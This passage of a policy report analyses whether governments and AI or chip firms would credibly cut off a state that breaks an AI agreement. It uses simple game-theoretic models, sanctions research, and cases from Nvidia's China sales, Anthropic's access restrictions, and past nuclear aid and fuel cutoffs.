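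Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing and had passed $65 billion by July 2026, about seven times its level seven months earlier, according to a Weiss Ratings investor newsletter, *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Revenue might have grown even faster without the order, but the order plainly did not cause customers to leave en masse.

In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again, and that such measures could do "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome (quoted in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Discussing a separate dispute over the Pentagon's use of its models, the company told investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic's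 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A foreign government worried about being cut off could react in the same ways.

An 18-day interruption with an apology and a full restoration is a mild test of a supplier's reputation. Customers may forgive one such interruption but not a third. They also had little chance to leave, because changing suppliers takes longer than 18 days and the company's older models kept running. Revocation under an AI agreement might last for years, which would give customers elsewhere time to change suppliers if they concluded that the provider was unreliable.

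### Promising not to stop

Suppliers can respond to such fears by promising continuity. Microsoft did so in April 2025, more than a year before the Anthropic order, when European governments were uneasy about their dependence on American companies. In *Microsoft announces new European digital commitments*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that if any government ordered the company to suspend or end its cloud operations in Europe, it would promptly challenge the order, in court if necessary. Microsoft promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also planned to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court.

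This offer reassures a hospital or a ministry, but it is an obstacle for a government that wants to threaten a cutoff, even though Microsoft remains subject to American law and did not promise to disobey a lawful order. Suppose the recipient is certain that a cutoff will come and will last as long as its defection, but expects a lawsuit to delay it. The recipient gets 16 a period until the court rules and 6 a period afterwards. With δ = 0.9, the threat still deters if supply continues for up to four periods after the defection begins, but if the recipient can count on five, it does better to defect.

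The backup arrangements could weaken a threat further. If a European partner could keep running a service without the American company, the service would be much like downloaded model weights, which nobody can take back. A provider state that wanted its threats to be believed would have to stop its firms from promising such backups for benefits covered by the agreement, or insist on an exception if the recipient defects.

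Firms have a commercial reason to resist imposing cutoffs. Customers who worry about losing access can turn to a competitor that promises not to cut them off, or to open-weight models that they can run themselves. Lo predicts that foreigners denied the best American models will mostly switch to cheaper Chinese ones that are good enough, though his column includes no figures showing that they have. If such a substitute exists, the firm that gives its customers the weakest assurance of continued supply loses business. The agreement also loses some of its leverage, because a defector could switch just as easily.

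### Telling punishment from unreliability

The two reputations conflict only if observers can't tell why a cutoff happened. Suppose a customer in another country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the provider is erratic and an 80 per cent chance that it is principled. An erratic provider has a 30 per cent chance of cutting off any recipient in a given period, whatever the recipient has done. A principled provider cuts off 90 per cent of defectors and nobody else. The provider then cuts off one recipient.

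If the customer is sure that this recipient defected, the chance that the provider is erratic falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent.

If the customer sees only a one-in-ten chance that the recipient defected, the estimate rises to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 45 per cent.

The same cutoff can therefore make the provider look more dependable or much less dependable. With these numbers, it improves the provider's reputation for reliability if observers think there was at least a one-in-three chance of a defection.

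Published conditions help because they let observers compare a cutoff with a rule that existed beforehand. The June order was not based on any such rule. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The government may have had good reasons for the order, but allies could not check them and had no rule for predicting when another cutoff would happen.

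A rule is not enough if the evidence of a defection is secret. Intelligence agencies may be the first to discover a hidden training project, and publishing what they know could reveal how they found it. The provider would have to choose between an early cutoff that looks arbitrary and a later one that it can justify in public. Waiting is risky if the defection is about to become irreversible. Inspections by a body that other recipients trust would make the choice easier, because the provider could cite the inspectors' finding without disclosing its own sources.

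Narrow targeting also helps by sparing bystanders. The order of June 2026 was broad mainly because it applied to people by nationality, which an online service doesn't normally know. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Weiss Ratings saw no public evidence that Anthropic had built such a check, and expected another order with immediate effect to lead to another broad shutdown.

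Restricting access by location is much easier. AI companies already decline to serve certain countries, and large customters sometimes enforce those rules themselves. Lo reports that Goldman Sachs in April and JPMorgan Chase in June stopped their Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models, on a strict reading of the company's terms of use. The banks could read those terms in advance, and the cutoff did not affect their offices elsewhere. A provider could similarly revoke access throughout a defecting state's territory, or only for its government's accounts, although some users would evade the restriction through foreign subsidiaries and resellers.

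The "trusted partners" scheme would also limit the threat to fewer countries. A country on the list could feel safe when Washington cut off another country, and would have less reason to build its own models. But if the list guaranteed access whatever a member did, Washington could no longer use the threat of withdrawal to hold members to their promises. Membership would have to depend on continued restraint, and members would have to believe that Washington would remove a country that broke its promises.

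Even with a clear rule and a precise target, carrying out threats conflicts to some extent with being a reliable supplier. A car maker in a defecting state did not choose its government's policy and probably could not have prevented it. Even if the cutoff is justified, the car maker sees a supplier that stopped supplying. Companies in countries that have kept their promises may wonder what their own governments will do in five years, and some will pay for a second supplier. The provider can persuade these customers that it is predictable, but it cannot promise them continuity while threatening their governments with a cutoff.

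## Why AI firms may keep serving a defecting state

This report has so far treated the provider as a single decision-maker that both makes the threat and bears its cost. In practice, a government would sign the agreement and make the threat, but a private company would have to stop running the models or selling the chips. The company would lose the sales, while the security gained by bringing a defector back to restraint would go to everyone, including competitors that had given up nothing.

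Suppose the provider earns 3 per period from supply, of which 2 is profit for the provider firm and 1 is goodwill for the provider state. A one-period cutoff that was certain to restore restraint permanently would be worth 72 to the country as a whole. If the firm's share of that were 1 per cent, it would gain 0.72 and lose 2 in profit, so it would not stop selling for security reasons alone.

The state's decision depends on how much weight it gives to the firm's loss. The table assumes δ = 0.9, as before.

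| Weight the state gives to the firm's lost profit | Cost of a cutoff to the state per period | Chance of success needed for a one-period cutoff | Longest cutoff the state would start if certain of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4% | 20 periods |
| The same as its own losses | 3 | 4% | 12 periods |
| Twice its own losses | 5 | 7% | 9 periods |

A state that ignored the firm's losses could hold out longer than the provider in the earlier examples. It could outlast even the recipient with stockpiled chips, which could hold out for 15 periods. But a state might count the firm's losses double because the firm employs many people or has powerful friends, and it would then give up sooner than the single provider. Separating state and firm therefore makes the threat more credible if the state can just give the order, as Washington did to Anthropic in June 2026, but less credible if the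 firm can influence the order or how officials enforce it.

### How a firm can respond to an order to stop

If a firm complies fully, the defecting state loses the whole benefit, and the threat is as strong as in the original example. But the firm has several ways to keep some of its sales.

An AI firm can lobby for an exemption, or for a delay long enough to make defection worthwhile for the state. It can sell the state a weaker product that the rules still allow. It can also formally comply but make little effort to find out whether its resellers and foreign customers are passing the service on.

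A firm may also leave the market before anyone orders it to, perhaps because it expects new rules or finds the customer too risky. This damages the agreement, even though it looks like the most obedient response. Once the benefit is gone, the recipient gets nothing from restraint and 6 from defection, and the state can no longer threaten to withdraw the benefit.

| What the firm does | What the recipient can lose per period | Chance of revocation needed to deter it |
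|---|---|---|
| Stops all supply after a defection | 10 | 60% |
| Lets a fifth of the service leak through resellers | 8 | 75% |
| Sells a substitute worth 3 to the recipient | 7 | 86% |
| Does both | 5 | No chance is high enough |
| Left before the defection | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The state can punish a firm that breaks the rules, but it must want to catch the firm, and the fine must be large if violations are hard to detect. If illegal sales earn the firm 2 a period and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of catching it, the fine must exceed 20 to remove the profit.

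### Governments that would rather not enforce

Most research on sanctions examines when they change the target's behaviour. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, ask when a government is willing to enforce sanctions against its own companies. In their game-theoretic model, the government announces sanctions and then decides whether to enforce them. They find that it often has a reason not to, because strict enforcement loses its own firms business, even though lax enforcement leaves the target with little reason to give in.

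Competition from abroad would make this dilemma worse in the AI example. If a foreign supplier can replace 60 per cent of what the recipient would otherwise lose in a cutoff, the recipient loses only 4 a period. That is less than the 6 it gains from defecting, so even a certain cutoff doesn't deter it. The provider's firm still loses its profit of 2 and may not win the customer back. A government that expects this has good reason to announce a cutoff and then let its own firm keep selling quietly, so that the foreign supplier doesn't take the business.

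The problem is smaller where the provider's firms are well ahead of their competitors, because the recipient can't replace what they sell. It is also smaller if every potential supplier belongs to the agreement, but then the suppliers have to trust one another. Drezner (2000) found that enforcement difficulties, rather than disputes over the terms, undermine sanctions that several countries impose together. Private firms evade the sanctions for profit, or governments go back on their commitments. A coalition of AI providers could have both problems, since each firm would like its competitors to obey the cutoff while it keeps the customer.

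If only one firm stops selling to a defecting state, it loses the business to a rival and the state is barely affected. Firms therefore find an order that binds all of them easier to accept than a request for voluntary restraint.

### When the recipient recruits a company

In Bapat and Kwon's model, firms want to trade for their own reasons. A state that receives aid can also give a company a reason to lobby for it. Villanger modelled this in *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (Chr. Michelsen Institute, 2003) to try to explain why donors are lenient. He cites a 1992 World Bank finding that borrowers met only about half of the Bank's conditions, while the Bank released nearly 100 per cent of the loans.

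One of his examples is the Ghanaian loan of 1992. Some of the pressure on Ravi Kanbur to release the money came from private companies, Ghanaian and foreign, that had contracts with the government and feared it would pay them late if the Bank withheld the loan. Villanger points out that a government aware of this link could cut spending where it would hurt such companies most. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the government was doing this on purpose or had run out of money.

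His model has a donor, a recipient and a company that does business with both. The recipient dislikes the donor's conditions but would accept them to get the aid. The donor thinks aid without the conditions is wasted, so it would rather not pay a recipient that ignores them. If it dealt with the recipient alone, its threat to withhold aid would therefore be credible, and the recipient would comply. But the donor also wants the company to keep its business in the donor's country.

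Each year the recipient decides whether to meet the conditions, and the donor then decides whether to pay. Next, the company decides whether to put some new business in the donor's country or abroad. Finally, the recipient decides whether to hire the company to build a road. The recipient would like to threaten to deny the company the contract unless it punishes a donor that withholds aid by putting the new business abroad. In a single year this threat is not credible, because the recipient wants the road and will hire the company whatever happens. The company knows this and puts the business in the donor's country, so the recipient has to meet the conditions.

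If the three deal with one another indefinitely, the recipient can offer the company a better price than usual every year for as long as it cooperates. The company then has something to lose. Villanger shows that the donor will keep paying a recipient that never meets the conditions, provided that four requirements hold:

- The donor would rather pay and keep the company's business than refuse and lose it.
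- The company values the future contracts more than it would lose by moving business abroad once.
- The recipient gains more from unconditional aid than the better price costs it.
- The recipient would still pay the better price after the donor had refused aid and the company had punished it.

If m₁ is the usual price of the contract and m the better one, the company is willing to punish the donor when

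cost of moving once < (m − m₁)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ten times the yearly price difference, so a small yearly bonus can pay for an expensive act of pressure.

The same arrangement could protect a defector from a cutoff in the AI example. Take the earlier case in which supplying a forbidden project does the provider an expected harm of 5. Continued supply leaves the provider with −2 and a cutoff leaves it with 0, so on its own it would choose the cutoff. Now suppose a company with a contract in the recipient state can respond to a cutoff by moving a project abroad, which would lower the provider's payoff by 4 and the company's by 3. A cutoff would then leave the provider with −4, so it keeps supplying. The recipient has to pay the company only a little over 0.3 a period for its help. The recipient could pay up to 5.4, because it gets 16 a period while the arrangement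 lasts and only 10 from keeping its promise.

The company never has to move anything, because a provider that foresees the punishment keeps supplying. An outsider would see an ordinary contract and a lenient government. The provider would have been better off never offering the benefit, since it would then get 0 rather than −2. Villanger's donor is in the same position.

He offers anecdotes rather than a statistical test, and the model applies only if the company is both important enough to influence the government and willing to move business that it would rather keep at home. A leading AI developer would find it hard to leave a country that controls its access to chips and can forbid it to export its models. A company planning a large data centre has more freedom, because it can choose another country before construction starts.

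Villanger suggests handing the decision to an agency that doesn't care where the company invests, guaranteeing the company against losses, or having the donor and the company deal with the recipient through a joint body. The joint body works only if it gives little weight to the company's interests.

### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has tried most of these responses in China. The case shows how a government and a firm behave when a security policy deprives the firm of a large market. It doesn't test revocation under an agreement, because China had not promised to give up frontier AI in return for the chips.

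On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced export restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia brought out another permitted chip, the H20.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip also needed a licence for sale to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about 10 per cent of its revenue, and could not deliver another $2.5 billion.

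Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the restrictions. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December he said he would also let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse such exports and told them to review each application instead.

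This time the government took its share as a tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan but had to pass through the United States, which charged 25 per cent on them before they went on to China (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

A government that takes a share of the sales has a financial reason to let them continue. However, the amount was small for the federal government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and the tariff would have raised about $600 million if customs had valued them at the sale price. Huang's lobbying, and his argument that American firms should not abandon the market, were probably more important. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's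 exit* (2026) quotes him calling such a retreat "a disservice to our country" in April.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors the company had no current plans to resume them. She did not say why it had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

### Several possible reasons for the halt

Huang had resigned the week before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links the closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales to reports that he had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that national security was changing Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China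 Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Fear of legal and political trouble is therefore a plausible motive for stopping the sales.

Beijing had also limited how much Nvidia could sell in China. AsiaOne reports that China restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Stopping shipments costs a firm much less when the customer's government is already blocking them.

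Nvidia could also easily afford to stop its licensed sales to China. Its total revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, according to results it published the same day, and those sales were about 2 per cent of it. Revenue had grown by $19.6 billion since the previous quarter, roughly eight times the value of the sales. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, note that Nvidia's forecast, like its previous one, assumed no revenue from selling computing chips for data centres in China. The company therefore didn't have to lower its investors' expectations.

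One licence condition may have made the sales harder to replace. The January rule, as published in the Federal Register, required an exporter to certify that selling to China would not delay any American customer's order. If the certification was true, no American buyer was waiting for those chips. Nvidia might still have found buyers in other countries or used the manufacturing capacity for newer products.

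The halt is consistent with all these motives, and Nvidia may have acted on several. This makes the halt weak evidence that a chip firm would give up a valuable market for security. Nvidia gave up 2 per cent of its revenue under political pressure, when the buyer's government was already refusing most of the goods. A year and a half earlier, when about 10 per cent of its revenue was at stake and Chinese companies were keen to buy, it had lobbied to keep selling.

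The company's attitude may also change with its leadership. Jones said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him the following week (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*).

### The November rule and Southeast Asia

While Nvidia was withdrawing from China, Washington was closing a loophole in its export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could rent them in data centres abroad. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Chinese internet companies had spent two years building such centres in Southeast Asia.

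BIS filed a new rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, although the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called it a proposed rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They can still supply qualifying buyers with American headquarters without one, but must report the sales. A licence is also required for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or to their foreign subsidiaries. Existing providers of this remote access have until February to get one, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026).

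The rule closes a loophole and costs American firms sales, a step that Bapat and Kwon's model suggests a government will often avoid. But the government had left the loophole open for years, and the Journal saw the rule as a sign of how the Huang affair was influencing policy. Strict enforcement may therefore depend on a scandal or on the target being a rival. A provider state would find it harder to investigate its own leading company in order to cut off an ally.

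Some of the leniency remains. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) had assured genuine, compliant data-centre operators that they did not have to shut down existing operations. Such an assurance protects firms that invested in good faith, but it also lets a customer keep using chips that the government would no longer allow it to buy.

In late November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Yicai Global describes the suspension as temporary. The rule requires licences for the sales but does not ban them, so Nvidia was more cautious than the law required, at least for any customer that qualified for the American exclusion or might have obtained a licence. A firm that fears penalties may stop serving lawful customers along with forbidden ones, so under an AI agreement a government may find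 it hard to control how far a cutoff spreads, even when firms are trying to obey.

The cost also falls on companies that neither make nor use the chips. Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) reports that banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance. The builders and lenders behind a half-finished data centre have a strong interest in getting the restriction lifted, and a recipient seeking the kind of allies described in Villanger's model could start with them.

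### Sales that firms chose to give up

Firms sometimes turn customers away without a government order. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to any company in which owners from China or another unsupported country held more than 50 per cent, wherever that company operated. It cited legal and security risks, including that Chinese authorities could force such companies to hand over data and that customers could use its models to develop competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the firm low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had just passed $5 billion.

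Some Chinese companies got around the restriction. According to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from July 2026, ByteDance reimbursed engineers who used personal subscriptions through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Anthropic's models through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said that it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, and sources told the newspaper that it was working to close the gaps. A firm that would rather keep such customers would probably let many more through than Anthropic did.

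In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with its models and train a competing system on the answers. A customer that copies the product can cost a firm more than it pays, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep trying to turn such customers away. An AI firm would have the same reason to cut off a state that had secretly begun training a frontier model, but less reason if the state's forbidden project did not rely on copying.

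In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian and its partners had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Employees protested, some by occupying the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Smith said Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved its data elsewhere.

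Microsoft did not disclose what the withdrawn services earned, but it must have been a tiny share of the company's revenue, which was $282 billion in the year to June 2025. The Associated Press had reported that an earlier contract with the whole ministry was worth $133 million over three years, or about $44 million a year.

| Sales at stake | Share of the firm's revenue | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|
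| Nvidia's H20 sales to China, early 2025 | About 10% | Lobbied to resume them after the government restricted them |
| Anthropic's sales to Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | About 4%, if the loss was $200 million | Stopped most of them voluntarily |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, late 2026 | About 2% | Stopped them although the government allowed them |
| Microsoft's services to an Israeli unit, 2025 | Under 0.02%, judging by the earlier contract | Stopped them after press reports and staff protests |

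Four cases don't establish a threshold, and they differed in more than share of revenue. The firms that stopped voluntarily also faced risks from continuing, such as copying, legal trouble or a staff revolt. Still, none of them gave up a market it badly needed.

An AI agreement might make a cutoff harder. Recipients that gave up developing frontier AI would rely on the provider's firms, which could come to depend on them for a large part of their sales. A firm that earned 15 per cent of its revenue from a close ally would be closer to Nvidia's position in early 2025 than to Microsoft's. Public pressure would not necessarily favour a cutoff either, since staff who protest against helping an army may not support disconnecting an ally's schools.

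### What suppliers lose, and who can bear it

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, measures the cost of American export controls to American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under them. In the weeks around the announcement, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5 per cent worse than market movements would have predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Their bank loans, profitability and employment also fell.

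The share prices reflect investors' expectations of lost business, which may be too high or too low, but the falls in profit and employment suggest that at least some of the damage was real. Affected suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers made up for the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Nvidia's reported caution in Southeast Asia therefore fits this pattern, although the company is probably unusual in being able to lose a market and keep growing.

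Growth has two opposite effects on a firm's willingness to stop serving a state. If other buyers are waiting, the firm can replace a lost customer quickly. But if the recipient's own market is growing, stopping also means giving up larger sales in later years. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a constant profit of 2 a period is worth 20 today, while one that grows by 5 per cent a period is worth about 36. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly 13-fold between August 2025 and July 2026. If its sales to Chinese-owned companies had grown as fast, the $200 million it gave up would have become about $2.6 billion a year.

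Debt makes a loss harder to bear. Suppose two firms each have revenue of 100, running costs equal to a fifth of revenue, and fixed costs of 40 for data centres and staff. One has no debt and makes a profit of 40. The other pays 30 in interest and makes 10. If each firm cuts off a recipient that brings in 10 of revenue, it saves 2 in running costs, so its profit falls by 8. The firm without debt still makes 32, but the indebted firm makes only 2. If the recipient brings in 15, the indebted firm loses money and has to borrow more or sell something to pay its lenders.

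An indebted firm will therefore fight harder for an exemption, and its government may find it hard to refuse if a default would hurt banks and other AI companies. A recipient could encourage this by signing large, long-term contracts that the firm uses as security for loans. Villanger describes similar pressure on an American bank. A Philippine construction company whose debts were seven times its equity wanted a loan to buy equipment from one of the bank's most important American clients. Ten minutes after an executive of that client telephoned the loan officer, the bank's president called to insist that the request go to the loan committee, whether or not the borrower could repay.

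## When governments have and have not carried out costly cutoffs

Pressure like that telephone call seldom leaves a public record, but government decisions often do. The United States and the European Union have several times had to decide whether to cut off a country that had broken a condition, and declassified files, recorded votes and court papers show what they stood to lose. The closest precedents for an AI agreement involve nuclear weapons, because the provider also wanted other states to give up a dangerous technology. In an American grain embargo, much of the cost fell on American farmers. When the EU froze funds for Hungary, it risked a Hungarian veto.

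### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

In 1976 Congress passed the Symington amendment, which barred aid to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan under this law in 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. The Carter administration had been pressing Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, to abandon the country's nuclear programme, but it eased that pressure after the invasion, as documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show.

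Congress then made an exception for Pakistan in *22 USC 2375*. The statute cites the Soviet presence in Afghanistan as grounds for military aid and lets the president waive a nuclear restriction if he decides that aid is in the national interest.

The United States kept giving Pakistan aid even though it knew the country was trying to buy nuclear weapons technology. In July 1982, President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to tell Zia in secret that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" of these attempts. Publicity could have endangered the aid, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes a later dispute inside the US government over whether to enforce its "red lines". An official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suspected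 that the State Department had influenced a Pakistani smuggler's trial to avoid upsetting relations with Pakistan.

Congress tightened the law in 1985. The Solarz amendment required an aid cutoff if a country illegally tried to obtain American material for a bomb, and the Pressler amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Two years later, American investigators caught Arshad Pervez trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's nuclear programme. According to papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the Solarz amendment required a cutoff and that "presidential credibility" would suffer further without one. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying Pakistan. The National Security Archive found that the White House used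 loopholes to avoid the sanctions.

A president can use a waiver to continue aid even while admitting that the recipient broke the rule, by citing the national interest. To continue aid through certification, he has to declare that the recipient meets the condition. The Pressler condition was easy to meet for several years, because a country can do almost everything needed to build a bomb before it possesses one. But certifying became harder as the evidence accumulated, and the president could stop the aid by not signing.

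The cutoff came in 1990, eight years after Walters confronted Zia and a year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. President George H. W. Bush said he could no longer certify Pakistan. In 1995, Senator Larry Pressler told the Senate that 28 F-16 fighters ordered by Pakistan were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan kept its programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

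After the attacks of September 2001, the United States again needed Pakistan's cooperation and resumed large-scale aid. By 2005 the administration was asking Congress for $698 million for the next year, as part of a five-year package of $3 billion. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied nuclear technology to other states. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress feared that the need for Pakistan's cooperation would prevent a forceful response to Khan's transfers, as it had prevented one in the 1980s.

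### Fuel for India's reactors

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build the Tarapur nuclear power station near Bombay and to supply its fuel for 30 years, as ThePrint recounts. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which would end nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India had never agreed to that condition, so it would see a cutoff as a broken contract.

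India asked for 19.8 tonnes of fuel in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later. The United States held up both requests while it sought wider inspections, which India refused. In May 1980 the United States decided to license the fuel anyway. A State Department official said a major factor was the wish for closer ties with India given the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran (The Christian Science Monitor, *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium*, 1980). President Carter gave Congress a similar reason when he ordered the shipment in June (Carter, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, 1980).

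Carter was overruling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had voted 5–0 against the shipment because it considered it illegal under the 1978 Act. Congress could still block the fuel if both houses voted to, and the House did by 299 votes to 98, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Secretary of State Edmund Muskie argued that the sale would preserve good relations and some influence over India's nuclear policy, and Carter telephoned half a dozen senators. The Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking the fuel, according to the League's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980), so two senators changing sides would have stopped the shipment.

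Before the vote, Senator Frank Church asked for a written assurance that the administration would not release the second shipment until Tarapur needed it, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. This delay would have kept some of the fuel under American control, so Washington could still have threatened to withhold it.

The CIA thought American dealings with India would probably not strengthen the advocates of nuclear weapons in South Korea and Taiwan for some years. Argentina complained that Washington was treating it worse than India, but Argentina was itself trying to buy American uranium. On this evidence, leniency towards India did little immediate damage to the credibility of American threats elsewhere.

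In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over the supply of reactor fuel. The United States could then stop its own shipments without breaking with India, and India kept its reactors running without opening its other facilities to inspection. The dispute then shifted to spare parts. Nine senators, including Pressler, put forward a resolution on the export of reactor components (*Senate Resolution 198*, Congressional Record, 1983).

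### North Korea's fuel oil

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) supplied the oil and was to build the reactors. Its board consisted of the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union.

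In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme. On 14 November, KEDO announced that it would suspend oil shipments from December and resume them only after North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the programme (Kerr, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*, 2002). The board decided this after a long internal debate, and it let a tanker already on its way deliver its 47,000 tonnes (Los Angeles Times, *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea*, 2002).

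The United States had little to lose by stopping the oil. It was paying for much of the oil, and the American envoy James Kelly saw "very little support" in Congress for paying any more, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 06 November, 2002* (2002). South Korea had more to lose because its government was trying to improve relations with the North.

North Korea called the decision a "wanton violation" of the agreement in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002). It then restarted its plutonium reactor and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Arms Control Today, KEDO also suspended work on the unfinished reactors a year later, by which time North Korea claimed to have extracted plutonium from its spent fuel. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

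The cutoff may not have caused all of this, since the enrichment programme suggests that North Korea already wanted another route to a bomb. But North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in exchange for the oil, and it ended the freeze once the oil stopped. Withdrawing benefits over a partial violation can lead the recipient to abandon the commitments it was still keeping.

In the AI example, suppose a defector still keeps half of its promise, which is worth 4 a period to the provider, but will drop that too during a cutoff. A one-period cutoff then costs the provider 7 instead of 3. If a failed cutoff leads back to half-restraint when supply resumes, the cutoff is worthwhile only if it has more than a 19 per cent chance of restoring full restraint for good. The earlier figure was 4 per cent. If a failed cutoff ends all restraint permanently, the condition is

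99q + 27(1 − q) > 70, that is, q > 0.6.

Tolerating half-restraint forever is worth 70. From the next period on, full restraint is worth 99, and supplying a recipient that shows no restraint is worth 27.

### The grain embargo

In January 1980, President Carter responded to the invasion of Afghanistan by stopping about 17 million tons of wheat and feed grain that the Soviet Union had ordered. The embargo punished the invasion rather than enforcing a promise attached to the grain, but it shows a government accepting a large and obvious commercial loss.

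Carter tried to spread that loss. The government bought grain from farmers, raised the price at which it would lend against their crops and took over contracts that exporters could no longer fulfill. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the government had never tried to offset the effect of such a suspension on American agriculture before. According to Agri-Pulse, the Department of Agriculture spent about $2.2 billion, and the agricultural economist Alex McCalla thinks the measures "probably helped" farmers in the medium term.

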